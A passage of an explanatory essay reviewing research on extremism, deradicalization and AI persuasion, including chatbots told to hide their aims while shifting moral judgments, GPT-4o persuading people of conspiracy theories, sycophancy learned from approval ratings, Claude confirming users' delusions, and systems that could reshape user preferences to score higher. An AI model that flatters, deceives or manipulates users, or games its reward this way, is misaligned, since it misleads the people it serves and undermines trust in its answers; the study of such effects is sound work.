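*Assessing Violence Risk among Far-Right Extremists*, a study of far-right chat groups, fits this separation. It found messages about a threat to the existence of white people in every group it examined. Talk of an inevitable race war appeared mainly on Iron March, a forum whose users wanted to hasten society's collapse. Because belief in the threat was common to all the groups, it can't explain why some members are more violent than others, but expecting or wanting a war might.

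*Cognitive and behavioral radicalization* (Wolfowicz and colleagues, 2021) pooled research on who becomes radical in opinion or behaviour. Demographic characteristics such as age and education tended to have the weakest links to radicalization. Experiences and attitudes had stronger links, and the strongest tended to be with psychological traits and with factors that also predict ordinary crime. Beliefs about the enemy are therefore one cause among many. Perceived threat does consistently affect attitudes, if not violence. *Counter‐narratives for the prevention of violent radicalisation* cites an earlier meta-analysis of 95 samples in which all five kinds of threat examined were related to how people saw another group.

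Styles of thinking may also play a part. *Cognitive Inflexibility Predicts Extremist Attitudes* (Zmigrod, Rentfrow and Robbins, 2019) found that, among 1,047 people in Britain and the United States, those who adapted less easily in tests of mental flexibility were more likely to endorse violence to protect their nation. Those who endorsed it were in turn more willing to die for the nation. Less flexible people might also be slower to change their judgments after a correction, even if they have the same values as everyone else, but the study did not test this.

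Companions can matter more than ideology to people who fight, as well as to people who join. Atran writes that people almost never kill and die for a cause alone, but for each other. Yet he reports that fighters for Islamic State and for the Kurdish militant group PKK said they would abandon comrades who were willing to compromise their beliefs. If some of these fighters had joined to be with friends, a value they learned from the group had become more important to them than their reason for joining.

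### Leaving

Researchers distinguish *disengagement*, which means giving up violence, from *deradicalization*, which means giving up the beliefs behind it. Hamid and colleagues cite research suggesting that former extremists rarely change their beliefs and more often lose the motivation to defend them. The fall in their own participants' willingness to fight resembles disengagement on a small scale.

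Arguments against the ideology have had limited success with the people who most need to hear them. One experiment reported this result in its title, *Do Counter-Narratives Reduce Support for ISIS? Yes, but Not for Their Target Audience*. A campaign can improve its average result by persuading people who were never likely to join, without preventing any violence.

The best-known evaluation of a deradicalization programme comes from Sri Lanka. The Tamil Tigers fought for a separate Tamil state until the army defeated them in 2009, and the government then put thousands of their members through rehabilitation that included vocational training and education. In *Deradicalizing Detained Terrorists* (2018), Webber, Kruglanski and colleagues found that detainees who received the full programme became less extreme over a year than those who received little of it. After release, former detainees were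 also less extreme than similar Tamils who had never been in the programme. Webber and colleagues think the programme worked by giving people a new way to feel that their lives mattered.

On that explanation, the programme gave people another way to meet an ordinary need that they had once met by fighting. It would not have had to correct their factual beliefs or change what they cared about for its own sake. But detainees had an obvious reason to tell interviewers what the government wanted to hear, and some may still have been wary after their release. The Tigers had also lost the war, and a person can want a Tamil state as much as ever but see no point in fighting for one without an army. Rehabilitation separated the detainees from their units, so new company may explain some of the change.

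To separate these possibilities, researchers would have to ask former members what they now believe about the enemy, whether they would still refuse to trade the old cause for anything, and whom they spend their time with. The Tigers are also a poor case for studying false beliefs. The Tamils' complaints of discrimination had a real basis, so correcting a falsehood could not have been the main task. Someone leaving a white supremacist group has more false beliefs to unlearn. If a former member found new friends but still believed in the "great replacement," he would stay peaceful only as long as those friendships lasted.

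## Chatbots that change moral judgments and factual beliefs

Nazi schools and racist groups taught falsehoods and contempt together, so nobody can tell how much each contributed. Researchers can separate the two by instructing a chatbot either to argue about right and wrong without planting any falsehood, or to dispute facts without discussing morality. They have now tried both, but in separate experiments.

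### Five minutes on an immoral act

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a chatbot could change the moral judgments of 53 people recruited at the University of Hong Kong, whose average age was 23. Participants read eight one-sentence descriptions of acts, such as a manager promoting a relative who does her job badly, or a teacher hitting a pupil's hand with a ruler for falling asleep. For each act, they rated from 1 to 9 how immoral it was and how much punishment it deserved, talked to a chatbot for five minutes, and rated the act again. For four of the acts, the chatbot discussed the act and tried to shift the participant's view. For the other four, it chatted about something harmless, such as whether cats or dogs are better. About two weeks later, 47 of the participants rated all eight acts again.

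The chatbot argued for leniency if the first rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5. If the rating was exactly 5, the chatbot picked a direction at random. Its instructions were to rely mainly on questions and never to reveal its aim.

Average ratings moved in the direction the chatbot pushed, both up and down. Among the 26 people with follow-up data whom the chatbot had pushed to judge certain acts more strictly, the average rating of those acts rose from 3.19 to 4.44 straight after the conversation and was 4.67 two weeks later. In the full group of 47, the average of the ratings the chatbot tried to lower fell from 7.48 to 6.98 and then to 6.81. The average for undiscussed acts barely changed. Teng and colleagues write that the effect strengthened over the two weeks, but the further change was not statistically significant in either direction.

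Judgments about punishment mostly stayed the same. They shifted modestly overall right after the conversations, but this shift had disappeared by the follow-up two weeks later. The exception was acts that the chatbot had presented as worse, for which ratings of deserved punishment had risen from 3.23 to 4.25 by the follow-up.

Regression to the mean could explain some of the change in ratings. An unusually high or low rating is partly a matter of chance, so a second rating of the same act tends to be closer to the average, and the chatbot nearly always argued in that direction. The average rating of the undiscussed acts barely changed, but that doesn't rule out regression, because high ratings drifting down and low ratings drifting up would cancel out.

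Teng and colleagues respond by splitting the undiscussed acts into those that people first rated above 5 and those they rated below. Neither set changed noticeably over the five minutes, while ratings of the discussed acts did. This is a good answer for the immediate effect but a weaker one for the lasting effect, because by the follow-up the high ratings of undiscussed acts had fallen significantly too. Ratings that the chatbot had already lowered held steady over the same period, which Teng and colleagues take as a sign of lasting persuasion. But this also means that the drop for undiscussed acts was catching up with the drop for discussed ones. Comparing first and final ratings for discussed and undiscussed acts that started equally high would settle the matter, but they don't report that comparison.

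Talking about an act for five minutes may also moderate an extreme view by itself, because people have time to think of reasons for the other side. Testing this would require randomly assigning which way the chatbot argues, so that it sometimes urges people who judged an act harshly to judge it even more harshly.

### Whether the judgments were values

The study measured judgments of eight particular acts, although its title refers to moral values. Three of the acts involve favouritism: the manager and his relative, a judge who takes a case in which his friend is the defendant, and a player who passes only to his friends. If talking about the manager had made someone care less about impartiality, they should also have become more lenient about the judge, even after a conversation about cats. Teng and colleagues didn't test for this. The average judgment of undiscussed acts stayed flat, which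 gives no sign of such an effect, but many participants heard arguments for strictness about some acts and leniency about others, so any wider effects could have cancelled out.

The chatbot may also have changed what participants believed about the acts. A one-sentence description of what a manager did leaves nearly all the facts open. When arguing for leniency, the chatbot was supposed to mention considerations such as the pressure people were under and whether the harm could be undone. A participant who imagines that the manager had nobody else to promote will judge him less harshly without valuing fairness any less. In the correction test's scoring, this changes U, the unfairness of the act, but not w, the weight on unfairness.

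Participants found the persuasive chatbot and the neutral one about equally likeable and convincing. Teng and colleagues infer from this that the participants were unaware of the influence, but people can notice that a chatbot has an agenda and still like it.

Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, avoided the problem of regression by choosing at random which way the chatbot would argue. They had 124 people judge 20 moral dilemmas alone, discuss them with a chatbot a week later, and judge them alone again two weeks after that. One chatbot argued from moral rules, such as never intentionally killing an innocent person, and the other argued for whatever produces the most well-being overall.

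In ten of the dilemmas, a harmful act would do more good than harm. In the other ten, a similar act would do too little good to justify it, so both ways of thinking reject it. The usual method turns the answers into two scores:

outcomes = R₁ − R₂

rules = R₂ ÷ (1 − outcomes)

R₁ is the share of harmful acts a person rejects when the acts do little good, and R₂ is the share they reject when the acts do a lot of good. Someone who rejects nine of ten acts that do little good and five of ten that do a lot scores 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 for outcomes and 0.5 ÷ (1 − 0.4) = 0.83 for rules. If that person later rejects only three of the ten acts that do a lot of good, the outcomes score rises to 0.6, but the rules score falls only to 0.75.

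Each chatbot raised the score that matched its arguments and left the other roughly unchanged. Immediately after the conversations, the two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations on the rules score and 0.98 on the outcomes score. Two weeks later, the differences were 0.53 and 0.73.

These scores are closer to w than a rating of one manager is, because they summarize how someone weighs rules against results in many cases. However, participants judged the same 20 dilemmas each time and may have remembered their answers. A second experiment, with 274 Americans, therefore tested for effects on subjects the chatbots had not discussed. After the dilemmas, participants rated 11 proposed policies, including legal euthanasia, compulsory vaccination and gun restrictions. The rules chatbot raised people's rules scores, which seems to have made them less willing to vote for all 11 policies, whether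 a policy appealed more to the left or the right. The outcomes chatbot had no such effect.

This is the best evidence so far that a chatbot can change something as broad as a value. But participants rated the policies in the same session, so nobody knows whether the wider effect lasts. Lyu and colleagues also estimated that effect indirectly, by tracing differences in policy views through the rules score, and this method works only if nothing else affects both the score and the policy views.

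Only one of these experiments used Schwartz's questionnaire. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) gave 200 Americans three real dilemmas from people seeking advice, such as whether to take a better job in another city when one's partner wants to stay. After writing advice on each, participants answered a third of the questionnaire. Before advising on the second dilemma, 150 of them talked to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which were instructed not to recommend anything or promote any values. The other 50 read a fixed summary written by AI.

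Compared with reading, talking to a chatbot shifted people's priorities from other people's interests towards their own by 0.31 to 0.43 points on a six-point scale. Most of the shift came from higher ratings of values such as power and achievement. The difference had gone by the end of the third dilemma, which took about six minutes. This brief shift resembles the short-lived rise in security values among Finnish pupils after 11 September 2001, and it shows that a questionnaire given straight after a conversation may record what is on people's minds rather than what they care about in the long term.

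Teng and colleagues suggest that influence from AI may outlast influence from people, because an earlier study found that conformity to other people's opinions faded within about three days. But they did not compare their chatbot with a human persuader. *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026) also found that a chatbot's counterarguments substantially changed moral judgments, but it had no human persuader for comparison either.

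### Talking people into conspiracy theories

Early research on chatbots and false beliefs was more hopeful. In the two main experiments of *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), talking with a chatbot that answered each person's own reasons for believing a conspiracy theory lowered belief by 16.8 and 12.3 points out of 100. The paper challenged the view that evidence can't persuade people who believe conspiracy theories because they want to believe them.

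Two years later, some of the same researchers tested whether a chatbot could do the opposite. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, asked 2,724 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, then argued for or against the theory.

| Version of GPT-4o | Change in belief when it argued for the theory | Change when it argued against |
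|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | +13.7 | −12.1 |
| Standard | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard, with instructions to use only accurate claims | +4.8 | −11.2 |

OpenAI's own safeguards made almost no difference. Telling the model to be accurate helped much more, partly because it then declined to argue for the theory about 15 per cent of the time. It could still mislead people by selecting true facts and leaving out their context. Without that instruction, the model was on average about equally effective at arguing for and against a theory, but very large changes were more common when it argued against one. With the safeguards removed, 16 per cent of people who heard arguments against a theory moved by at least 40 points, compared with 8 per cent of those who heard arguments in favour.

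The false arguments also made people more inclined to believe other conspiracy theories that the chatbot hadn't mentioned, and raised their trust in AI more than hearing the truth did. One participant was initially 49 per cent sure that the government sprays chemicals from planes to control behaviour. By the end, the participant was 99 per cent sure and wrote that everyone needed to stand up to those in power. Anyone who objects to being poisoned would feel the same if they believed this, so what sounds like a new moral conviction may only reflect a stronger factual belief.

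Everyone who had heard the false arguments then learned that the chatbot had misled them, and talked to another chatbot that rebutted its claims one by one. In the experiment without safeguards, this lowered belief by 17.7 points, to below its starting level. Beliefs that are a few minutes old are therefore easy to correct, at least when people also learn that the source misled them. Costello and colleagues could not test how long the false beliefs would have lasted, because they corrected them in the same session. They also didn't ask about values.

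### Persuasion and accuracy in politics

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 models try to change the views of 76,977 British adults on 707 political issues, and checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims the models made. They randomly varied the models' instructions. Telling a model to focus on facts and evidence moved people's views by 10.6 points out of 100, compared with 8.3 when they told it only to be as persuasive as possible. Telling a model to appeal to people's own moral outlook changed views less than that basic instruction did.

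The extra facts were less reliable. Raters judged 62 per cent of the claims accurate when a March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use information, and 78 per cent when it was given other instructions. Making more claims made a model more persuasive, but a model that makes many claims gets more of them wrong. The falsehoods themselves probably didn't persuade people, since explicitly telling one model to make things up increased its inaccurate claims but made it no more persuasive. After a month, between 36 and 42 per cent of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

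If facts move political opinions more than moral appeals do, much of the change is probably the kind Hume described, where people keep their values but form new beliefs, true or false, about how to serve them. Correcting the false claims should then reverse part of the change, though Hackenburg and colleagues did not set out to test this.

Writing assistants can influence people's views without arguing with them. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some used an assistant whose suggestions favoured one side, and both their writing and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards shifted towards that side. In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, Williams-Ceci and colleagues (2026) found the same effect in two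 experiments with 2,582 people in total. The topics included the death penalty and whether felons should vote, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

Part of this effect may come from the writing itself. In the multi-laboratory test of cognitive dissonance, people who wrote against their own view changed their attitudes whether or not they had been free to refuse. Someone who accepts a suggested sentence about the death penalty does the same on a smaller scale. Rahman and colleagues note that most people in the writing experiments didn't notice the influence and that warnings didn't reduce it. Warnings seem to work better when the persuasion is open. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that a general warning before a conversation with a persuasive chatbot gave people some protection.

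### Debunking antisemitic theories

One experiment tested whether changing people's beliefs about a group also changes their feelings about it. For *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, Rabb, Levontin and colleagues recruited 1,224 Americans who believed at least one antisemitic conspiracy theory, such as that powerful Jewish families manipulate world events. Some discussed the theory with Claude, which was instructed to debunk it. Others talked to Claude about working from home, or only read that their belief was a dangerous conspiracy theory.

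Debunking lowered belief by 13.1 points out of 100 compared with the conversation about working from home. It didn't measurably change how favourably the sample as a whole saw Jews, but many participants hadn't disliked Jews to begin with. Among the 266 who started out with an unfavourable view, debunking raised ratings of Jews by 7.3 points compared with the working-from-home conversation.

The debunking worked slightly less well on the most hostile participants, so their belief probably fell by no more than about 13 points. If so, their feelings moved by more than half a point for every point of belief. In Coppock and colleagues' fact-checks of campaign claims, feelings moved by less than 0.05 points for every point of belief. A theory about what Jews are secretly doing seems to support hostility to Jews far more than one campaign claim supports hostility to a politician. Telling participants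 that their belief was dangerous had much less effect than debunking it, so the debunked participants were probably not just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

Rabb and colleagues estimate that about half of each change remained a month later. That estimate depends on using each person's immediate change to predict their later one. When they simply compared the groups after a month, they still found a difference in belief, but any difference in feelings towards Jews was too small to detect.

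The experiment is an incomplete test of correction because most participants went on believing. Average belief in the debunked group fell from 82 to 67 and had risen to 70 a month later. The remaining hostility may have rested on this remaining belief, or it may have been a belief echo, an effect on attitudes that persists after a belief is corrected. The experiment also measured favourability towards one group, which is an attitude, not a value.

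### The missing experiment

Rabb and colleagues cite a small British experiment in which 57 people heard the false story that Jews had stayed away from work on 11 September 2001. When their attitudes were measured afterwards, they had become more prejudiced. No chatbot experiment published by early December 2026 appears to have sustained a false belief for weeks and then measured people's values. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) points out that even the effect of repeated AI answers on beliefs over time is unknown.

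Such an experiment would need a falsehood that matters to participants but isn't about any real group. Researchers could run an eight-week online game in which teams draw real money from a common pot. Several times a week, participants would talk to a chatbot about what the other teams had done. One of those teams, Blue, would be made up of computer players run by the researchers.

The chatbot would invent thefts by Blue for half the participants and report accurately to the other half. Within each half, it would argue to some people that protecting one's own team matters more than treating others fairly, and offer the rest no moral opinion. Comparing the four groups would separate the effect of the false facts from the effect of the moral argument.

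Everyone would answer Schwartz's questionnaire before the game, after eight weeks, and again three months later. At the end of the game, they would all see the true record and estimate how much Blue had taken. They would then vote on whether to exclude Blue and whether to exclude Green, a new team with an identical record. The record should show a small amount of theft, because if Blue had taken nothing, the vote could not show whether participants gave fairness less weight.

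| Measure after the correction | If only the belief had changed | If dislike of Blue remained | If values had changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes to exclude Blue | Same as in the accurate group | More | More |
| Votes to exclude Green | Same | Same | More |
| Schwartz's questionnaire | Same | Same | Less universalism, probably more power |

Participants would also have to estimate Green's future thefts. Costello and colleagues found that belief in one conspiracy spreads to other conspiracies, so people might vote against Green because they now expect every team to steal.

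The experiment would have to be large. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations between two groups, researchers need roughly 16 ÷ d² people in each. A lasting change in values might be half the size of the brief one that Rahman and colleagues found, or about 0.2. Detecting it would take 400 people who heard false reports and 400 who heard accurate ones. If 27 per cent dropped out, as in Rabb and colleagues' follow-up, researchers would need to recruit about 1,100. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) tracked chatbot use for a month, but in only 67 people.

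Participants would agree beforehand that some of what they heard might be false, although this would make some of them suspicious. At the end, the researchers would explain the deception and offer a conversation that went through each false report, as Costello and colleagues did. This debriefing can be relied on to correct beliefs, but not to restore values. The deception would have done little lasting harm if people's values recovered too. Otherwise, the researchers would have found the effect they were looking for by changing people's values in a way they might not be able to undo. They should therefore start with a week of false reports, and try a longer period only if participants had fully recovered three months later.

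Researchers could avoid the deception by starting with people who already believe something false, as Rabb and colleagues did. They could repeat the debunking over several months, until many participants had given up the theory, while a randomly chosen half received the debunking later. They could then use Schwartz's questionnaire and questions about other minorities to check whether anything besides the belief had changed. This could not reveal how participants acquired their values, but it would test beliefs that some had held for decades, which an eight-week game cannot reproduce.

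## AI assistants rewarded for approval and return visits

In the persuasion experiments, researchers told the chatbot what to argue. A commercial assistant can reinforce false beliefs without being told to if the company trains it on what people like, because people like hearing that they are right.

### How ratings can reward agreement

Developers first train a language model on a vast amount of text and then adjust how it answers. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the second stage for ChatGPT. The model writes answers to a prompt, and the company scores them with several *reward signals*, such as whether they are correct, safe and liked by users. Training then makes the model more likely to give the kinds of answer that score highly. Developers often also train a second model, called a *preference model*, to predict which answers people would prefer,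 and use its predictions as a score.

Suppose the voter in the housing ballot tells an assistant that the immigrant group commits most of the town's crime, and asks for help with a letter supporting the plan. One answer praises the voter's concern and supplies the letter. Another mentions the police records first. The voter gives the first answer a thumbs-up and comes back the next day for more help. Neither the rating nor the return visit is evidence of who commits the crime. If enough users behave like this voter, training will favour the first kind of answer, though nobody at the company meant to spread a falsehood. Researchers call a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy *sycophancy*.

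Something like this seems to have happened in April 2025. OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. OpenAI ran no tests for sycophancy before the release. Some expert testers said that the update's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because a small group of users who tried it had liked it.

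OpenAI changed several things at once, so it's unclear from this episode how much the ratings contributed. Still, a leading company trained a model on users' approval, and approval in a trial helped persuade the company to release a version it soon regretted.

There is less documentation on return visits. OpenAI says it looks at usage patterns when it tests a new model, so how much people use a version can affect whether the company releases it. It does not say that it rewards models during training for bringing people back. But *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) cites engineers elsewhere who trained a short-video recommender to retain its users, and others who trained chatbots for engagement.

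OpenAI admitted in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement after the withdrawal, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback, and it promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. Neither statement gives the actual weights, so outsiders can't check how closely the training matches its stated aim.

### When the system can change the preferences that score it

Even if an AI assistant is rewarded for users' long-term satisfaction, which seems a better target than a thumbs-up, it can satisfy them by changing what they want into something easier to provide.

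AI researchers usually represent what a person wants as a fixed *reward function*, a rule that assigns a number to each thing the system might do. Carroll and colleagues let the rule depend on the person's *cognitive state*, which covers preferences, beliefs and emotions, and let the system's actions change that state. In their main example, a system can either show a man called Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them once turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist, and doing nothing once turns him back. Bob's scores depend on his state:

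| | System does nothing | System shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he is at first | +10 | −100 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | +100 |

Suppose the system makes this choice once a day, and Bob scores each day according to how he feels at the time. If the system does nothing for n days, it collects 10n. If it shows him conspiracy theories every day, it loses 100 on the first day and gains 100 on each day after that:

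total = −100 + 100 × (n − 1) = 100n − 200

Over two days, converting Bob scores 0, which is worse than the 20 for doing nothing. Over three days it scores 100 against 30, and it stays ahead over any longer period. The ten-day totals depend heavily on whose preferences are used to score them.

| Over ten days | Bob's preferences each day | Bob's original preferences throughout | The conspiracy theorist's preferences throughout |
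|---|---|---|---|
| System does nothing | +100 | +100 | −1,000 |
| System shows conspiracy theories | +800 | −1,000 | +1,000 |

A system trained on the first column of scores will convert Bob, although the original Bob would have hated the result. The system doesn't have to intend to manipulate him, because training reinforces whatever scores well. If Bob rates the system only once, at the end, after it has changed his mind, even one day is enough for this to happen, because he gives +100 instead of +10. Carroll and colleagues think ordinary training on human feedback resembles this case, because people judge answers after reading them.

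The numbers don't reveal whether Bob's values have changed. He may always have wanted to hear about threats to his freedom, and now believe there is one. For changes in belief, Carroll and colleagues mention a possible repair, which is to score each action as the person would if their beliefs were correct. If Bob's conversion was only a matter of belief, a correctly informed Bob would go on giving conspiracy theories −100, and the incentive to convert him would disappear. But if his values have changed, accurate facts won't settle which set of values should do the scoring. (Even for beliefs, somebody has to decide which ones are correct.)

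A second example shows why no formula can settle it either. Diana is tired and scrolling on the sofa, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. She hates being nudged, but after exercising she is glad of the nudge and wants more. The scores are the same as Bob's, yet many people would approve of the trainer and condemn the conspiracy theories, so their judgment must depend on something the scores don't capture.

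Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of scoring a system when preferences can change, and find a flaw in each. Scoring the system by Bob's original preferences protects him if he starts out sceptical, but if he starts out as a conspiracy theorist, the system will keep him one and even steer him back if he begins to have doubts. Another method allows only influence that every version of the person would prefer to the system doing nothing. This protects Bob but leaves Diana on the sofa.

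Changing how far ahead the system plans doesn't reliably help either. A system that plans only two days ahead leaves Bob alone. But clickbait is rewarded immediately and disappoints people later, so a short-sighted system will use it, while one that plans further ahead may not. OpenAI's promise to weight long-term satisfaction would therefore count against flattery that users get tired of, but it could also favour changing a user who will then stay satisfied for years.

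These examples prove only that such incentives can exist. Real people seldom convert in a day, and Carroll and colleagues chose the scores by hand. We need evidence from real conversations to know whether assistants actually reinforce false beliefs and whether users reward them for it.

### A week of conversations with Claude

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. To protect users' privacy, they had other versions of Claude do most of the reading. One version removed clearly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and another rated the rest from "none" to "severe" on three measures.

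| Measure | What counts as severe | Share of conversations rated severe | Share with signs that it had happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted reality | Claude confirms a delusion or makes up information | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| Distorted value judgment | The user systematically leaves moral judgments to Claude | Between 0.01% and 0.076% | None found |
| Distorted action | The user leaves many decisions, in several areas of life, to Claude | Between 0.01% and 0.076% | 0.018% |

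The most common severe problem appeared in about one conversation in 1,300. Sharma and colleagues calculate that, at this rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 with the problem. The risk varied by subject. About 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for one of the three distortions, compared with under 1 per cent of those on software, which made up around 40 per cent of all use.

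When Claude distorted reality, it most often did so by agreeing with what the user already thought, especially about other people's thoughts or feelings, and seldom by inventing things. In one group of severe cases, users suspected that someone was watching them, and Claude answered with words such as "CONFIRMED" and treated technical glitches and coincidences as proof. Users typically asked for confirmation, got it, built on it and asked again. In most groups of conversations, the distortion grew as the exchange went on.

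"Potential" here means that the first column of percentages counts conversations that could have distorted someone's view, whether or not they did. Sharma and colleagues follow Schwartz in treating values as broad guiding principles, but their measure of value judgments tracks how far people handed moral judgments over to Claude. A woman who asks whether her partner is manipulative, and accepts Claude's answer that he is, has mostly gained a belief about her partner. She may care about honesty and kindness exactly as she did before. Because Sharma and colleagues examined each conversation separately, with no earlier or later measurement of the same person, the study could not have detected a change in anyone's values over time.

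The last column of the table comes from what users wrote. In one group of about 50 cases, people came to believe in surveillance, fraud or someone's hidden love for them, and many seem to have acted on these beliefs by cancelling subscriptions, sending confrontational messages or ending relationships. Most kept believing. In another group of about 50, people sent partners, relatives and love interests messages that Claude had drafted or coached them to write, and often regretted it at once. Some wrote, "It wasn't me." Nobody knows how many people in the first group would have formed the same beliefs without Claude. These figures also probably miss many cases, because someone who regrets a message may never come back to report it.

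Two of the study's four authors work at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. Hardly anyone else could have done the study, because only Anthropic holds the conversations, and the findings don't flatter the company. But a Claude model rated Claude's conversations, and it may have missed faults that Claude models share. In a check against human raters, more than 95 per cent of its ratings were within one level of the human rating. That is a fairly loose standard on a four-level scale, since "moderate" counts as close enough to "severe". Other assistants, with other users, may have very different rates.

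Some users had become attached to Claude, most often treating it as a substitute therapist or a romantic partner, and some were distressed by message limits. Companion apps attract people who want this kind of bond. If a company scored its app by the length of each visit, an answer that made a lonely person feel guilty about saying goodbye would score well. Sharma and colleagues cite a study that identified six kinds of harmful behaviour in conversations with the companion app Replika posted on Reddit. They also cite two randomized trials of sustained conversation with AI, neither of which found a clear long-term benefit to well-being. People may therefore keep returning to an assistant that does them no measurable good, so return visits are a poor measure of whether it serves its users.

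### Whether users and preference models favour distortion

Ratings reward distortion only if users like it. Sharma and colleagues tested this on more than 500,000 other conversations, from late 2024 to late 2025, that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. On all three measures, conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a larger share of thumbs-up than the average conversation.

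Where there were signs that a distortion had actually happened, conversations in which people had adopted a false belief still got above-average ratings, while those in which they had made a judgment or taken an action against their own values got much worse ratings than average. The low ratings follow almost by definition, because the main sign of such a case was that the user expressed regret. The above-average ratings are more informative. Someone who doesn't know that a belief is false has no reason to mark the conversation down, so ratings are least able to detect false beliefs, the error that matters most here.

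None of this shows that users preferred the distortion itself. Long, personal conversations may get good ratings because they are warm or make the user feel listened to, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a more honest reply. The pattern did hold within each subject area, so it isn't just that people rate conversations about relationships more generously than those about software.

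Distortion also became more common in the rated conversations over the year, with a sharp rise around June 2025. Anthropic had released new models shortly before, but the increase over the year was gradual, and the people who leave ratings may have changed. As models make fewer simple mistakes, for example, fewer people will leave ratings to complain, so personal conversations will make up more of the sample.

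Companies can train on a preference model's scores instead of raw ratings, and those scores may be a better guide than the average user's thumbs-up. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 3,600 conversations in which a user invited distortion, for instance by asking Claude to confirm a claim, and kept the 360 most likely to produce it. Claude wrote 32 answers to each. The researchers then used the preference model to select the top-scoring answer from larger and larger sets of these answers. As the sets grew, the selected answers should have contained more distortion if the model favoured it and less if the model penalized it.

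Neither happened much. In this respect, choosing answers with the preference model gave similar results to choosing them at random. This is evidence against the simplest version of the worry, that training on preferences steadily pushes an assistant towards confirming whatever people believe. But it also means that a model trained to value honesty did not provide reliable protection. The test used artificial conversations and only one company's preference model. The automatic grader also sometimes classified nearly identical answers differently, which could have hidden a modest effect.

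### What being told they are right does to people

Ratings measure what people like, but finding out how agreement affects them takes an experiment with random assignment. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) first measured how sycophantic 11 models were, using 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose only posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong. The models took the writer's side 51 per cent of the time. The human figure is zero only because of this selection, so the gap exaggerates the difference between a model and an ordinary reader. The models, which included GPT-4o and versions of Llama 3, are no longer the newest.

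Three experiments with 2,405 Americans then tested the effects. In two of them, people imagined being the person in the wrong in one of these disputes and read a reply that either supported or criticized their actions. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds. Afterwards, they rated on seven-point scales how right they had been and how willing they were to apologize or otherwise put things right.

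In the real conflicts, people who had talked to the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves 1.04 points more in the right than people who had talked to the critical one, and 0.49 points less willing to repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes, at 1.53 to 2.04 points for being in the right and 1.03 to 1.45 points for willingness to repair. Cheng and colleagues also looked at participants' letters to the other person. Half of those who had received a sycophantic reply apologized or admitted fault, compared with three quarters of the others.

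People nevertheless trusted the sycophantic version more, rated its answers as better and were about 13 per cent more inclined to use it again. A company that chose between the versions on those measures would pick the one that made people less willing to apologize. However, participants reported only their intention to return, and nobody tracked whether they did.

Cheng and colleagues did not include a neutral chatbot for comparison because, they explain, people tended to read neutral replies as approval. So it is unclear how much of the difference came from one chatbot making people more stubborn and how much came from the other making them more apologetic.

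The sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider that person's point of view, and someone who has heard nothing about the harm they caused will think there is less to apologize for. This is a simpler explanation for the drop in willingness to apologize than a loss of concern for other people. In the correction test's terms, U may have shrunk while w stayed the same. Questions about other conflicts could have revealed a change in w, but the researchers didn't ask any.

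If an assistant took someone's side in quarrels for years, the person might act on a flattering picture of each one, lose friends and perhaps come to think that apologizing is weakness. These steps are plausible given how habits and self-justification can work, but no study of sycophancy has followed people long enough to observe them.

### When influence on values is illegitimate

An assistant can't avoid influencing people, and a tutor or therapist that influenced nobody would be useless. It is hard to say which influence wrongs the person. Nora Ammann, whose work on legitimate value change Carroll and colleagues cite, observes that people's values change throughout life, through reflection, new information and new experiences. For Ammann, an important part of what separates legitimate changes from illegitimate ones is self-determination, which is how far the person directs the change.

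This helps distinguish Diana's case from Bob's. If Diana hired the trainer because she wanted to become someone who enjoys exercise, the nudges serve a change that she chose, but Bob never asked for his outlook to be changed. The same point explains why Bob's later approval is little evidence that the process was acceptable, since he would approve of his new outlook however he had come by it.

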